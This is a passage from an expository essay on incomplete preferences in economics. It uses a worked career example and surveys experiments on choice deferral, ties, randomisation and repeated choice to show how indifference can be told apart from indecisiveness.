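Suppose Una scores each career on pay and on creative freedom. Law gets 80 for pay and 30 for freedom, and music gets 30 for pay and 80 for freedom. She isn't sure how much pay should count, but thinks that any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable, with freedom getting the rest. Her raise adds 10 points to the pay score for law. It is enough to look at the two extreme weights:

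| Career | Value if pay has weight 0.4 | Value if pay has weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 50 | 60 |
| Law with the raise | 54 | 66 |
| Music | 60 | 50 |

Law with the raise beats law without it on both weightings. But music still beats the improved legal career if pay has the lower weight, so only a raise of more than 25 points would settle the choice. If Una narrowed the range of weights to between 0.49 and 0.51, a raise of just over 2 points would be enough. The size of the improvement she needs therefore depends on how much the comparison between the careers changes with the weighting. If two legal jobs differ only in pay, both weightings favor the better-paid one, which fits Messerli and Reuter's finding that a small improvement settles most choices between similar firms.

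A person may also be undecided about facts. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) distinguishes indecisiveness in tastes from indecisiveness in beliefs. Una might know exactly how she weighs money against music but be unwilling to put a single probability on winning an orchestral post. She would then have one utility function and several probability estimates, and would prefer music only if it had the higher expected utility under every estimate. Learning how many clarinettists find work could resolve this kind of indecision, but it would not help someone who knows all the facts and cannot decide how much pay should count.

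The different utility functions do not represent an ambivalent person's conflicting feelings. They contain no information about how strongly she feels, since multiplying every function in the set by 100 leaves all of her preferences the same. Una's functions could have the same pattern of agreement and disagreement over two desserts as those of Sartre's student over his mother and the war. And someone like Swindell's John, who has decided for his family but still feels drawn to the Church, is ambivalent even though he has a settled ranking that one utility function can represent.

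The representation also keeps strict preference transitive, because if every function ranks A above B and B above C, every function ranks A above C. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports failures of both completeness and transitivity in the same data on choice under uncertainty. Existing traditions mostly relax only one of these assumptions. A model that relaxes both is coherent in principle, but nobody had yet put it in the form that standard theories of risk use or tested it against data. Failures of transitivity matter for Eliaz and Ok's test, which relies on transitivity to interpret a third option.

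### Choice frequencies and three diagnoses

Ok and Tserenjigmid extend the third-option test to people who choose differently on different occasions. They count an option as one that a person would take from a menu if she chooses it with any probability above zero. They then define three ways in which a stable preference could lie behind her varying choices:

- Indifference: she has a complete ranking, and chooses with positive probability exactly those options that are best on the menu.
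- Indecisiveness: her ranking may be incomplete, and she chooses with positive probability exactly those options that nothing else on the menu beats.
- Experimentation: she has a complete ranking and chooses a best option most often, but sometimes tries others, and never tries a worse option more often than a better one.

They call the middle case "lack of strict preference", which is broader than indecisiveness because it also includes indifference. In one of their examples, someone splits her choices evenly between x and y and between x and z, but always chooses y over z. Indifference cannot explain this, because she would have to be indifferent between x and y and between x and z while preferring y to z, which a complete and transitive ranking does not allow. If x is music, y is law with the raise and z is law without it, her choices are the same as Una's.

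The diagnosis affects what an adviser should conclude about the person's welfare. Suppose she chooses A over B 70% of the time:

| Diagnosis | What the 70/30 split implies about her welfare |
|---|---|
| Indifference | A and B are equally good for her |
| Indecisiveness | She has no strict preference, and only third options can show whether A and B are equally good or incomparable |
| Experimentation | In the standard models, A is better for her, and she sometimes takes B to try it |

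An adviser who concluded that she was indifferent could give her whichever option was cheaper to provide. An adviser who concluded that she was experimenting would give her A. If she is indecisive between incomparable options, her choices don't give the adviser a ranking to act on, and a small saving on one option is no reason to think it better for her overall.

The same choices can fit more than one diagnosis. Suppose three jobs are worth 1, 2 and 3 to a person, but each time she considers a job she overestimates or underestimates its value by 0.7, with equal probability and independently for each job. She chooses job 1 over job 2 only when she overestimates the first and underestimates the second, which happens a quarter of the time. She also chooses job 2 over job 3 a quarter of the time, but she never chooses job 1 over job 3. Her choices fit indecisiveness, with job 3 better than job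 1 and no other strict preference. They also fit experimentation, with job 3 better than job 2 and job 2 better than job 1. An adviser would have to decide between these diagnoses on other grounds.

Ok and Tserenjigmid describe their conditions as necessary but not sufficient. The condition for indifference depends only on whether a probability is zero, so a person who chooses A over B 99% of the time can pass it, although a more natural interpretation is that she prefers A and occasionally makes a mistake. Anyone who chooses every option at least occasionally from every menu passes automatically, because her choices fit a ranking on which all options are equally good. Una would pass too if she once ticked "law without the raise" by accident and made similar slips on every other menu. Real people make such slips, so a test that depends on exact zeros is of limited use.

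Changing tastes are another possible cause of inconsistency, and adding a compromise option can help distinguish them from incomplete preferences. Suppose a person gives pay a weight of 0.4 on some days and 0.6 on others, and always takes the career that scores highest that day. Add a third career, advising musicians on their contracts, which scores 55 for both pay and freedom. Its value is 55 on either weighting, and one of the other careers always scores 60, so it always comes second. She sometimes takes it over law and sometimes over music when offered a pair, but never when all three are on offer. If she instead had incomplete preferences, and was willing to take any option that no other option beat, she would sometimes choose the compromise from all three. A researcher who offered only pairs would miss this difference.

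### A test that uses the size of the probabilities

Since exact zeros are fragile, a researcher might look at how often a person chooses each option. Suppose a woman chooses A over B half the time and A+ over A 90% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the even split means A and B have the same score, and the 90% means A+ scores higher than A by ln 9, or about 2.2. Because B has the same score as A, the model requires her to choose A+ over B 90% of the time as well.

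R. Duncan Luce's version of the model gives each option a positive weight, and the chance of choosing an option is its share of the total weight on the menu. If A and B each have a weight of 1 and A+ is chosen over A 90% of the time, then A+ must have a weight of 9, so it is also chosen over B 90% of the time.

Now suppose that she chooses A+ over B only 55% of the time. No set of scores fits all three figures, because the 90% and the 55% together imply that she would choose A over B only about 12% of the time, far from half. With 20 repetitions of each question, sampling error would rarely produce so large a discrepancy.

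The model also fails under any other fixed formula in which the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on their two scores, always rises with the first score and falls with the second, and is 50% only when the scores are equal. A and B still have the same score, so replacing one with the other cannot change how often A+ is chosen. The 55% therefore rules out every model that gives each option a single score and has noise that works the same way for every pair.

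It does not rule out experimentation in Ok and Tserenjigmid's sense. A woman who regards A+ as best, and A and B as equally good, might try B much more often than A when A+ is available. Their definition requires her to choose the better option more often in each pair, but does not limit how much more often.

The test also goes wrong if the researcher pools different people's answers. Suppose half of a group would choose law with or without the raise, 45% would choose music either way, and 5% would switch to law because of the raise. The group then chooses law over music 50% of the time without the raise and 55% with it. If everyone prefers more pay but sometimes ticks the wrong box when comparing the two legal jobs, the group could choose the job with the raise (A+) over the one without it (A) 90% of the time. Yet each person may have a complete ranking and not find the careers hard to compare.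 The researcher therefore needs figures for each individual. Even those do not show that a person's preferences are incomplete, because the same pattern can appear if her priorities change from day to day.

### When unlike options are harder to compare

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people choose less consistently between dissimilar options. In *Substitutability and Similarity in Binary Choices* (1969), Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo studied judgments of the relative size of geometric figures. For the same difference in size, people picked the larger figure more reliably when the two figures were similar, because similar figures were easier to compare. One figure's area must be larger than, smaller than or equal to another's, so incomparable areas can't explain the errors. People can therefore have trouble comparing two things even when a correct, complete ranking exists.

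He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility* (2024), describe a general model of this kind. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y)),

where u is an ordinary utility function, d measures how far apart the options are, and F rises from 50% as its argument rises from zero. If d is the same for every pair, this reduces to a model with a single score and uniform noise. If d is larger for dissimilar pairs, the same difference in utility has less effect on the choice.

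He and Natenzon show which choice probabilities fit such a model. If a person chooses x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time, she must choose x over z more often than the lower of those two rates, unless all three rates are equal. In the example, A+ beats A 90% of the time and A beats B 50% of the time, so A+ must beat B more than 50% of the time. A rate of 55% is enough, whereas Bradley–Terry requires 90%.

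Shubatt and Yang, in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), propose a measure of how hard two options are to compare. They add up the differences between the options on each attribute, ignoring which option each difference favours, and divide the overall difference in value by this total. The result is 1 if one option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, because there is no tradeoff. It is close to 0 if large advantages on each side nearly cancel out.

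The two careers can show how this works. Suppose a woman gives pay and freedom equal weight, so that she can simply add the two scores. Law and music both total 110, and law with the raise totals 120. Comparing the two legal jobs, the overall difference is 10 and the sum of the separate differences is also 10, giving a ratio of 1. Comparing the improved legal job with music, the overall difference is still 10, but the jobs differ by 60 on pay and 50 on freedom, so the ratio is 10/110, or 1/11. If F is the Bradley–Terry curve with the ratio multiplied by 2.2, the results are:

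| Comparison | Ratio | Probability of choosing the first option |
|---|---|---|
| Law and music | 0 | 50% |
| Law with the raise and law | 1 | 90% |
| Law with the raise and music | 1/11 | 55% |

These figures, which refuted Bradley–Terry, come from someone whose preferences are complete and transitive. For her, law with the raise is better than music, so every "music" answer to that question is a mistake. Una could give the same answers without making any mistake, because neither career is better for her. The test therefore shows that the difficulty of a comparison depends on the pair, but it doesn't show whether there is a ranking the person is struggling to find.

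Larger raises would give the researcher more evidence. With weights between 0.4 and 0.6, Una always chooses law once the raise exceeds 25 points. At 25 points, the woman with complete preferences would choose law over music only about 61% of the time, and her rate would climb gradually with further raises. She would also choose the better-paid of two otherwise identical legal jobs 90% of the time whether the raise was large or tiny, whereas in Bradley–Terry a larger raise makes the better-paid job more likely to be chosen. But a wider range of weights would change how large a raise Una needs before she always chooses law, and occasional errors would make that threshold harder to detect. Without independent evidence about Una's weights and error rate, a gradual rise could fit either account.

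The clearest evidence against this kind of complete preference would be a raise that had no effect on the choice between law and music. In He and Natenzon's model, any improvement that makes law better than music must make her choose law more than 50% of the time, if only slightly. A researcher would need about 800 independent answers to the same question from the same woman to have an 80% chance of telling 55% from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. She would probably remember her earlier answers long before then, so her answers would no longer be independent.

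## Experiments that let people choose both, postpone or randomise

A researcher who cannot ask the same question 800 times can instead allow more answers. Since at least 2006, economists have run experiments in which people could postpone the choice, accept either option, or have one picked at random, instead of naming one themselves. Most of these experiments put a price on at least one of the extra answers.

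Suppose Ella, who is indifferent between the two careers, can postpone her decision for a fee of 50p. She should refuse, because waiting would not get her a better career than she could have today. Una, who cannot rank the careers, might pay in the hope that the choice will be clearer next month, or to put off a decision she could not justify. Una might also pay to toss a coin, but Ella should not, because she can already pick at random for nothing by naming whichever career comes to mind.

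Paying to postpone is therefore evidence against indifference, but it is not evidence of incomparability in particular, because someone who suspects that one career is slightly better might also pay for time to work out which. Refusing to pay shows very little, because Una may think that another month would not help her. Both women could give an answer such as "either will do", since it usually costs nothing, so a researcher has to combine it with their answers to other questions.

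### Dislike, indecision and overload

A bookshop once offered the economist Thomas Schelling two attractive encyclopedias. He found it hard to choose and bought neither, although he would happily have bought one if it had been the only one there. Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, retells this story and sets out three models of why people postpone. A person may find none of the options good enough, may be unable to compare them, or may face more options than she can cope with. Suppose that C is clearly better than A and B, and good enough to buy. The models then predict:

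| On offer | Finds A and B not good enough | Cannot compare A and B | Cannot cope with more than one option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | postpones | takes A | takes A |
| B | postpones | takes B | takes B |
| A, B | postpones | postpones | postpones |
| A, B, C | takes C | takes C | postpones |

Schelling would have bought an encyclopedia if the shop had offered only one, so dislike does not explain why he bought neither of the two. Offering him an excellent third encyclopedia would have shown whether he was indecisive or overloaded, at least if overload depends on the number of options. He would have bought the third if he had merely been unable to decide between the first two, but would still have bought nothing if he was overloaded.

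In the model of indecision, a person takes an option only if she finds it at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise she postpones. She is more cautious than Una, who takes any option that no other option beats. Her choices therefore never look inconsistent from one menu to the next, whereas Una's can.

The model also gives a rule for telling indifference from indecisiveness. A person is indifferent between two options if, whenever both are on the menu, she is willing to take both or neither. She is indecisive between them if she never takes either while the other is available. Unlike Eliaz and Ok's test, this rule works without a third option, because an indifferent person would accept either of two options and an indecisive person would postpone.

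All this assumes that she postpones only when she cannot rank the options. Gerasimou cites 1998 work by the consumer researcher Mary Frances Luce, who found that people sometimes postpone because they expect to regret their choice and blame themselves. Someone like Swindell's John, who is still torn after deciding, could put off signing a form for that reason. Under the rule, he would then count as indecisive, although he has a ranking and is ambivalent about it.

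### Paying to postpone

In 2006, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer had participants choose between risky prospects and sure amounts of money, and let them postpone a choice until a later session at a small cost. Some did, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer took this as evidence of incomplete preferences. But a person who can rank all the options now might also pay to postpone if she expects her ranking to change by the later session, perhaps because she will know by then how much money she has.

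In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) used real goods instead of gambles. They ran two experiments at the University of St Andrews with five headsets that cost about the same but differed in brand and features. Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose a headset each time, and the other group could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

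At the end, the computer picked one menu at random for each participant, who then made a final choice from it. One participant in four won the headset they chose. In the second experiment, winners also received £8, minus £6 if they switched from their earlier choice of headset or 50p if they had postponed. In the first experiment, they received £7, minus £4 for switching or £1 for postponing.

When they did choose, people who could postpone were more consistent than those forced to choose. Most of those who postponed at least once departed from textbook behaviour mainly by postponing, rather than by making contradictory choices. The cautious model of indecision explained their behaviour better than a complete ranking did. Those who postponed also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisive personality, and in the forced group, indecisive people were more likely to contradict themselves.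 Some evidence suggested that the difference in consistency between the groups narrowed during the experiment, perhaps because people were working out what they liked. If so, some of them had gaps in their rankings that reflection could fill.

In the first experiment, participants may have postponed out of curiosity about how the headsets sounded, because they knew they could try them on before the final choice. The second experiment removed this reason by giving participants no chance to inspect the headsets and no new information.

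The expected fee for postponing once was also only about half a penny in the second experiment, because a given menu had a 1 in 26 chance of counting and the participant had a 1 in 4 chance of winning. A tired participant might well pay that to avoid comparing headsets. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that postponing cannot, on its own, identify incomplete preferences.

### Fifty menus of gift cards

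None of these designs lets a person accept two options, so an indifferent participant has to pick one and appears to prefer it. Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, removed this restriction. Participants in St Andrews chose among six bundles, each of two £10 gift cards for places such as supermarkets, coffee shops and a bookshop. They saw every menu of two, three or four bundles, 50 in all, and could tick as many bundles as they liked. Half of the 282 participants had to tick at least one. The others could instead answer "I'm not choosing now".

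Each participant started with £2.40. At the end, the computer picked one of the 50 menus at random, and her earlier answer to that menu determined what happened next:

| Earlier answer | Final step | Cash with the gift cards |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked some bundles but not all | She takes a bundle she had ticked | £2.40 |
| Ticked some bundles but not all | She takes a bundle she had not ticked | £1.20 |
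| Ticked every bundle | A random draw decides | £2.40 |
| "I'm not choosing now" | She takes any bundle | £2.10 |

A participant who likes one bundle on the menu less than the others should not tick everything, because the draw might give her that one. If she finds them all equally good, she loses nothing by ticking everything, or by ticking just one. The rule therefore lets her reveal her indifference but gives her no reason to do so.

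The analysis leaves out nine people who always postponed or always ticked everything, since their answers carry no information about a ranking. That left 138 in the forced group and 135 in the free group. In the version of December 2024, Gerasimou reports how they answered the menus of two:

| Answer to a menu of two | Forced group | Free group |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked one bundle | 83.8% | 74.5% |
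| Ticked both | 16.2% | 13.5% |
| Postponed | not available | 12.0% |

The share who ticked both bundles was only about 3 percentage points lower in the free group than in the forced group, while the share who ticked one was about 9 points lower. If the groups were otherwise alike, most of the people who postponed would have named a single bundle under forced choice, and a researcher would have recorded that as a preference. But the groups may have differed, since the free group took part in September 2019 and the forced group in January 2020 and September 2021.

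### Counting the choices to drop

Few people's answers fitted a ranking perfectly, so Gerasimou needed to measure how far the others were from fitting one. The standard measure, which Houtman and Maks introduced in 1985, is the smallest number of choices that a researcher must drop or change to make the rest consistent with some ranking. This works when people name one option at a time, because each answer either matches the ranking or doesn't, but an answer can match it partly when people can tick several options.

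Gerasimou therefore scored each answer by how much it overlapped with the ranking's prediction:

penalty = 1 − (number of bundles in both the answer and the prediction) / (number of bundles in either).

Suppose a ranking puts bundles P and Q equal first and R below them. On a menu of all three, it predicts that the person will tick P and Q. Her penalty is 0 if she does, 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 if she ticks only P, 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 if she ticks Q and R, and 1 if she ticks only R. A computer adds up the penalties over the 50 menus and searches for the ranking with the lowest total. Gerasimou counts a person as well explained if her total is at most 5, a tenth of the maximum.

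The computer repeats the search for three rules of behaviour. A person with a complete ranking ticks whatever is best. A person with an incomplete ranking may tick every bundle that nothing else beats, as Una would. Or she may follow the cautious rule, ticking only bundles at least as good as all the others and postponing if there are none.

In the 2026 data, one of these rules explained the choices of about 55% of participants well. A complete ranking was the best explanation for 33% and an incomplete one for 22%. None of the rules closely fitted the other 45%. In the 2024 version, a further 10% seemed either to settle for any acceptable bundle or to like random outcomes.

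Among the people whose choices were well explained, nearly 80% found at least two bundles equally good. This is hard to reconcile with Mandler's argument that exact indifference is rare, though the bundles were all worth £20 and people could easily have ticked the same options if they found them only nearly equal. Nearly two thirds of those with incomplete rankings, or roughly 40 people, were indifferent between some bundles and indecisive between others. Gerasimou presents this as the first time anyone had documented the distinction in people's choices.

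How well these experiments separate indifference from indecisiveness depends on which rule a person follows. Under the cautious rule, ticking both and postponing are different acts. But if she ticks every option that no other option beats, separating indifference from indecisiveness still depends on Eliaz and Ok's convention about third options. Incomplete rankings may also fit some people merely because there are so many possible rankings of this kind. Six bundles allow 204,844 incomplete rankings, compared with 4,683 complete ones, counting ties.

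### Other reasons to postpone or tick everything

Gerasimou tried to limit the effect of fatigue. Nobody could leave the laboratory during the first 50 minutes, so participants gained nothing by rushing. "I'm not choosing now" was always the last item on the list, and people often had to scroll down to reach it. Those who postponed took about 6 seconds on menus of two options, 10 on menus of three and 13 on menus of four, which suggests that they were reading the menus.

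People postponed on 12% of the menus with two bundles, 7% of those with three and 4% of those with four. Overload would lead them to postpone more often on longer menus, so it is not a promising explanation either. Indecision can explain the decline if a longer menu is more likely to include a bundle that beats the rest.

The payment rule suggests another explanation. A participant who ticked three bundles out of four could still choose freely among those three at the end and keep the full £2.40. On a long menu she could therefore keep most of her options open for free, while on a menu of two she had to pay 30p to keep both open. Gerasimou looked for people who treated the task as a choice of which options to keep open and found no notable pattern of this kind. But a design in which a random draw always decided among the ticked bundles would have prevented participants from keeping their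 options open in this way.

A person who expects her tastes to change also has a reason to postpone, even if she can rank the bundles at every moment. Postponing costs 30p, while choosing now and switching later costs £1.20. Postponing is therefore cheaper on average if she thinks there is more than a 25% chance that she will want to switch enough to pay for it. This probably explains few of the postponements, because the two decisions were within about an hour of each other and nobody learned anything new about the gift cards in between, but we can't rule it out from the answers alone.

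Ticking everything is ambiguous for a different reason. It leads to a random draw, so someone who enjoys a lottery, or would rather not be responsible for the outcome, would tick everything without finding the bundles equally good. In the forced group, 71% of people ticked everything at least once, compared with 60% of the free group, a difference of borderline statistical significance. This is roughly what one would expect if some indecisive people tick everything when they cannot postpone, in which case part of what looks like indifference in the forced group is indecisiveness.

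The free group was also more consistent, as with the headsets. Ignoring the menus on which they postponed, 17 of its 135 members (13%) made choices that fitted a complete ranking perfectly, against 5 of 138 (4%) in the forced group. Fourteen of the 17 had postponed at least once. Dropping a choice can never make the remaining ones less consistent, so Gerasimou tested whether having fewer choices could explain the result by simulating people who answered at random on exactly the menus that each participant had answered. Practically none of the simulated people was perfectly consistent, which shows that having fewer choices does not by itself produce consistency. But the simulation does not account for the possibility that people postponed on the menus where they would have made mistakes.

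### Lines of different lengths

A simple perceptual task shows how people use an extra answer when the options are comparable. In Duffy and Smith's *The random thickness of indifference* (2024), 113 people at Rutgers University–Camden repeatedly chose between two lines on a screen and earned more for choosing a longer line. One line was always 240 pixels long, and the other was 1 to 30 pixels shorter. If the computer later selected a choice for payment, a 240-pixel line paid $10 and a 239-pixel line paid $9.67. Participants knew that one line was always longer.

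Each person saw each of 12 pairs of lines ten times. Five times they had to pick a line, and the other five they could also let the computer toss a coin. Every pair had a right answer, so neither incomparability nor a conflict of values could explain why someone chose the coin toss.

With a difference of 1 pixel, people who had to pick a line chose the longer one 49.7% of the time, so they were guessing. When the coin was available, they used it in only 19% of trials with this pair. In the rest they named a line, and 44% of the time it was the shorter one. Of the 113 people, only one used the coin in all five trials with this pair, and 55 never used it. Across all 12 pairs, there were 518 cases in which someone used the coin at least once in five trials with the same pair, but she used it all five times in only three of those cases.

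People evidently do not always press an "either" button when they cannot tell two things apart. Some of the single ticks in Gerasimou's experiment may therefore have come from people who could not detect a difference between the bundles, so a single tick does not necessarily show a preference. Inconsistent use of a tie option also does not show that a person's view of the options has changed, because the lines stayed the same throughout.

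The experiment also suggests another explanation for why people who could postpone chose more consistently. Over the five closest pairs of lines, people who had to pick chose the longer line 60% of the time. When the coin was available, 63% of the lines chosen were the longer one. The improvement is small, but it occurred even though all the lines could be ranked correctly by length. Allowing an extra answer can remove some of the guesses, which makes the remaining choices look better whether or not any options are incomparable.

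Fatigue does not seem to explain why people used the coin, because they did not choose it more often as the session went on, even though their accuracy fell. Attitudes to chance do seem to matter, since use of the coin was associated with risk aversion and with how favourable people expected the toss to be.

Response times do not identify the cause. When Burone and Decancq (2026) offered 2,050 Dutch adults a "Don't know" answer in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, 26% could not rank the alternatives, and response times were longer in those cases, which fits indecisiveness. But Duffy and Smith's participants also took longer to ask for the coin than to choose the wrong line, and their only difficulty was seeing a small difference.

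### Randomising and paying for it

Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) used randomisation to look for incomplete preferences under uncertainty. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, participants repeatedly chose between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, both with the same two possible payoffs. They could also let a random device choose for them. As the known odds improve, a person with ordinary complete preferences should switch from the bet to the lottery and be indifferent at one point at most. Choosing the random device for several pairs is therefore hard to explain by indifference. About half of the participants behaved in a way that ordinary complete preferences do not explain.

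However, preferences that are complete but less usual might explain it. A person who dislikes unknown odds but is somewhat drawn to the bet may prefer a mixture to either option alone, much as an investor prefers to hold shares in two companies instead of one. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge the same difficulty in their work on randomising.

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti asked participants to rank gambles and let them say when they were unable to. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from the rankings and used the estimates to decide what to pay them, so it was in participants' interest to report accurately. About 40% reported some incompleteness. The method does not rely on randomising, because participants directly report the distinction that researchers have to infer in other experiments. But it depends on participants trusting an estimate they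 cannot check, and on their meaning the same thing by "unable to rank" as the researchers do.

Ong and Qiu (2023), in *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, studied a choice in which people have strong reasons on both sides. Their 192 participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide €20 and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A second player offered €4 therefore has to weigh the money against her wish not to accept unfair treatment.

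Each receiver first said whether she would accept or reject each possible offer from €0 to €10. She then set a probability of accepting each offer, in steps of 10%. Finally, for one randomly selected pair of allocations, she said whether she would pay each of several fees, from €0 to €2, to have her probability decide the outcome instead of her plain "accept" or "reject".

Most receivers (86.5%) randomised for at least two of the offers, and they set higher probabilities of acceptance for better offers. Of those who randomised, 66% were willing to pay to do so, and they would pay more when their probability of acceptance was close to 50%.

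Standard theory cannot explain such payments. If accepting is worth 50 to a receiver and rejecting is worth 60, an even chance of each is worth 55, less than the 60 she would get by rejecting. If both are worth 50, an even chance of each is also worth 50, so she might randomise for free but would not pay to do so.

Ong and Qiu explain the payments by assuming that a person has several utility functions and cautiously judges each option by the lowest value any of them gives it. Una, for example, values law at 50 and music at 60 under one weighting of pay, and law at 60 and music at 50 under another. The lowest value of either career is 50, but a fair coin toss between them is worth 55 under both weightings, so she would sacrifice up to 5 points for the toss.

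Unlike randomising for free, paying the fee rules out indifference. People who paid are also less likely to have moved the slider only because the experimenters provided one. The third of randomisers who did not pay may have been indifferent, or indecisive but unwilling to pay.

A receiver who pays to randomise may still be able to rank her options. She may think that accepting €4 is too lenient and rejecting it too harsh. If she accepts with a probability of 60%, the proposer's average payoff falls from €16 to €9.60, which is close to an equal share of the €20. A receiver who wants the punishment to fit the offer would pay to randomise for many offers and raise the probability of accepting as the offers improved. She would have a complete ranking in which a measured punishment comes first. The design gives her strong reasons on each side, so we can't tell from her answers whether she found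 the two outcomes incomparable or had ranked them and still felt torn.

The most direct comparison of these explanations is Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures*, which argues that earlier experiments could not distinguish between the leading theories of mixing and reports one that could. Incomplete preferences and a taste for mixtures each explained some of the observations, but together only a small proportion. Most of the mixing fitted stochastic choice, in which a person's choices vary by chance.

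## Experiments that repeat the same question

Most people who change their answer when a question is repeated never pay for a coin toss. They may be indifferent between the options. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, listed this among several ways of reconciling such reversals with the standard theory of choice. An observer can call someone indifferent between A and B if she chooses A over B and soon afterwards B over A, and indifferent between A, B and C if she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Davidson and Marschak warned that anyone who applied this rule to real data would probably find indifference everywhere.

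Occasional mistakes can make indifference spread. Suppose a woman compares ten jobs that differ only in pay, each paying $500 a year more than the last, and mistakenly picks the worse job once in each neighbouring pair. Under the rule, she counts as indifferent between neighbours. As with the cups of coffee, transitivity then implies that she is indifferent between the best job and the worst, which differ by $4,500 a year. A researcher who uses the rule therefore needs to check it, for example by testing whether one ranking with ties fits all of a person's answers.

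People may also repeat an answer because they remember it. In a pilot study, Davidson and Marschak found that people almost always gave the same answer when they saw the same pair of bets again, and their remarks suggested that they remembered their earlier answers. In the main experiment, 17 students made 319 choices each and never saw the same pair twice. Later experimenters have mostly repeated questions despite this risk, with other questions in between. If people still remember some of their answers, these experiments understate how inconsistent their choices would be without memory.

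### Ties in 75 choices

In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) tested how much inconsistency indifference can explain. In St Andrews and Bonn, 308 people chose from 15 menus of two to four lotteries, seeing each menu five times. Prizes ranged from nothing to £24 (€24 in Bonn), and nobody saw a lottery's outcome until the end. As in the gift-card experiment, people could answer "I'm not choosing now". One of the 75 decisions counted for payment. Anyone who had postponed that decision had to make it then and lost 50p, so each postponement cost about two thirds of a penny on average.

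Dohmen and Gerasimou pooled each person's five answers to a menu. If she chose lottery P twice and lottery Q three times, they treated both as lotteries she was willing to take. They then looked for a complete ranking, with ties allowed, that put exactly those lotteries at the top of each menu:

| What fits all 75 decisions | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A complete ranking without ties | 34 | 11% |
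| A complete ranking, but only with ties | 46 | 15% |
| No complete ranking | 228 | 74% |

Of the 274 people whose answers did not fit a ranking without ties, only 46, or about one in six, gave answers that fit a single ranking with ties. Still, more than half of the people who were consistent throughout would have looked irrational to a researcher who ignored indifference.

The test can miss people who are indifferent. If someone tosses a mental coin between two equally good lotteries, she has a 1 in 16 chance of picking the same one all five times on a given menu. If the same two lotteries are tied for best on four menus, she has a 23% chance of doing this on at least one of them. If she does, her answers probably won't fit any ranking.

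Like Eliaz and Ok's test, it can also count people as indifferent between two lotteries when they are not, if no other lottery on the menus separates the two. Dohmen and Gerasimou point out another rival explanation, random utility, in which a person always has a strict ranking but that ranking can change from moment to moment. Of the 80 people whose choices fit a complete ranking, 65 also passed the study's tests of random utility.

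### What practice removes

Pooling treats a mistake that someone later corrects as a sign of indifference. Dohmen and Gerasimou therefore also analysed each round of 15 menus separately, this time without allowing ties:

| | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| People whose choices fit a complete ranking | 34% | 57.5% |
| People with intransitive choices | 25% | 12% |
| Average number of choices that don't fit the closest ranking | 1.45 | 0.86 |
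| People who postponed at least once | 16% | 15% |
| Average time per decision | 20.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

The share of people with consistent choices rose by more than 23 percentage points, although they learned nothing new about the lotteries. Those who became consistent by the last round had scored somewhat higher on a reasoning test than those who never did (63% against 58%). This suggests many early contradictions were mistakes, or came from people who had not yet worked out what they liked. An indifferent person has no preference to work out, though she might become consistent by falling into the habit of giving the same answer.

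At the end, the researchers asked each participant which lottery she now preferred in every pair where her first and fifth choices had differed. Participants named their later choice in 71% of cases and their earlier one in about 25%, and said they did not know in fewer than 4%. They seem to have settled on a preference in most of these cases. But they could not answer "equally good", and some may have just repeated their most recent answer.

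Postponing did not decline with practice. As a group, participants postponed between 95 and 100 times in every round, about 2% of all decisions. Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that this persistence may be a sign of what Amartya Sen called assertive incompleteness, a gap in a ranking that more thought or information would not fill.

The pattern of postponements makes this less convincing. About two fifths of them came from one pair of lotteries, and 20 people postponed on that pair all five times. It was closely related to another pair:

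| First lottery | Second lottery | Postponements out of 1,540 |
|---|---|---|
| £20 (45%), £10 (30%), nothing (25%) | £24 (35%), £9 (40%), nothing (25%) | 59 |
| £20 (22.5%), £10 (15%), nothing (62.5%) | £24 (17.5%), £9 (20%), nothing (62.5%) | 192 |

The lower pair is the upper pair with every chance of a prize cut in half. Suppose a person, like Una, has several utility functions and can rank two lotteries only when all the functions agree. Halving the chances halves the difference in expected utility under each function but does not change which lottery has the higher expected utility. So if she cannot rank one pair, she cannot rank the other, and this kind of incomparability gives her no reason to postpone three times as often on the lower pair.

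Near-equality gives her a reason, because the smaller difference is harder to detect. Effort does too, because the percentages are more awkward and there is less to win. Dohmen and Gerasimou mention the complexity and low stakes of this pair. Incomparability could still explain some of the 59 postponements on the upper pair, since people postponed only 13 and 19 times on the two pairs where one lottery was plainly better.

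### Switching on purpose

Some people give different answers deliberately. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) gave 80 students in Los Angeles a series of choices between lotteries that paid in tokens worth 5 cents each. In an easy question, one lottery paid 85 tokens for certain and the other was equally likely to pay 12, 14, 16 or 96. In a hard question, one lottery was equally likely to pay 10 or 90, and the other had a 50% chance of paying 45, a 25% chance of paying 32 and a 25% chance of paying 56. In a few questions, one lottery could not do worse than the other.

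The students first answered each of ten questions three times, with the repetitions far apart and unannounced. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, after the researchers had told them about the repetition. 90% of students gave different answers to at least one question when the repetitions were far apart, and 71% still did when they came in a row. Nearly all the switching was on hard questions. Between a third and a half of students switched on each of these, compared with at most 6% on any other question.

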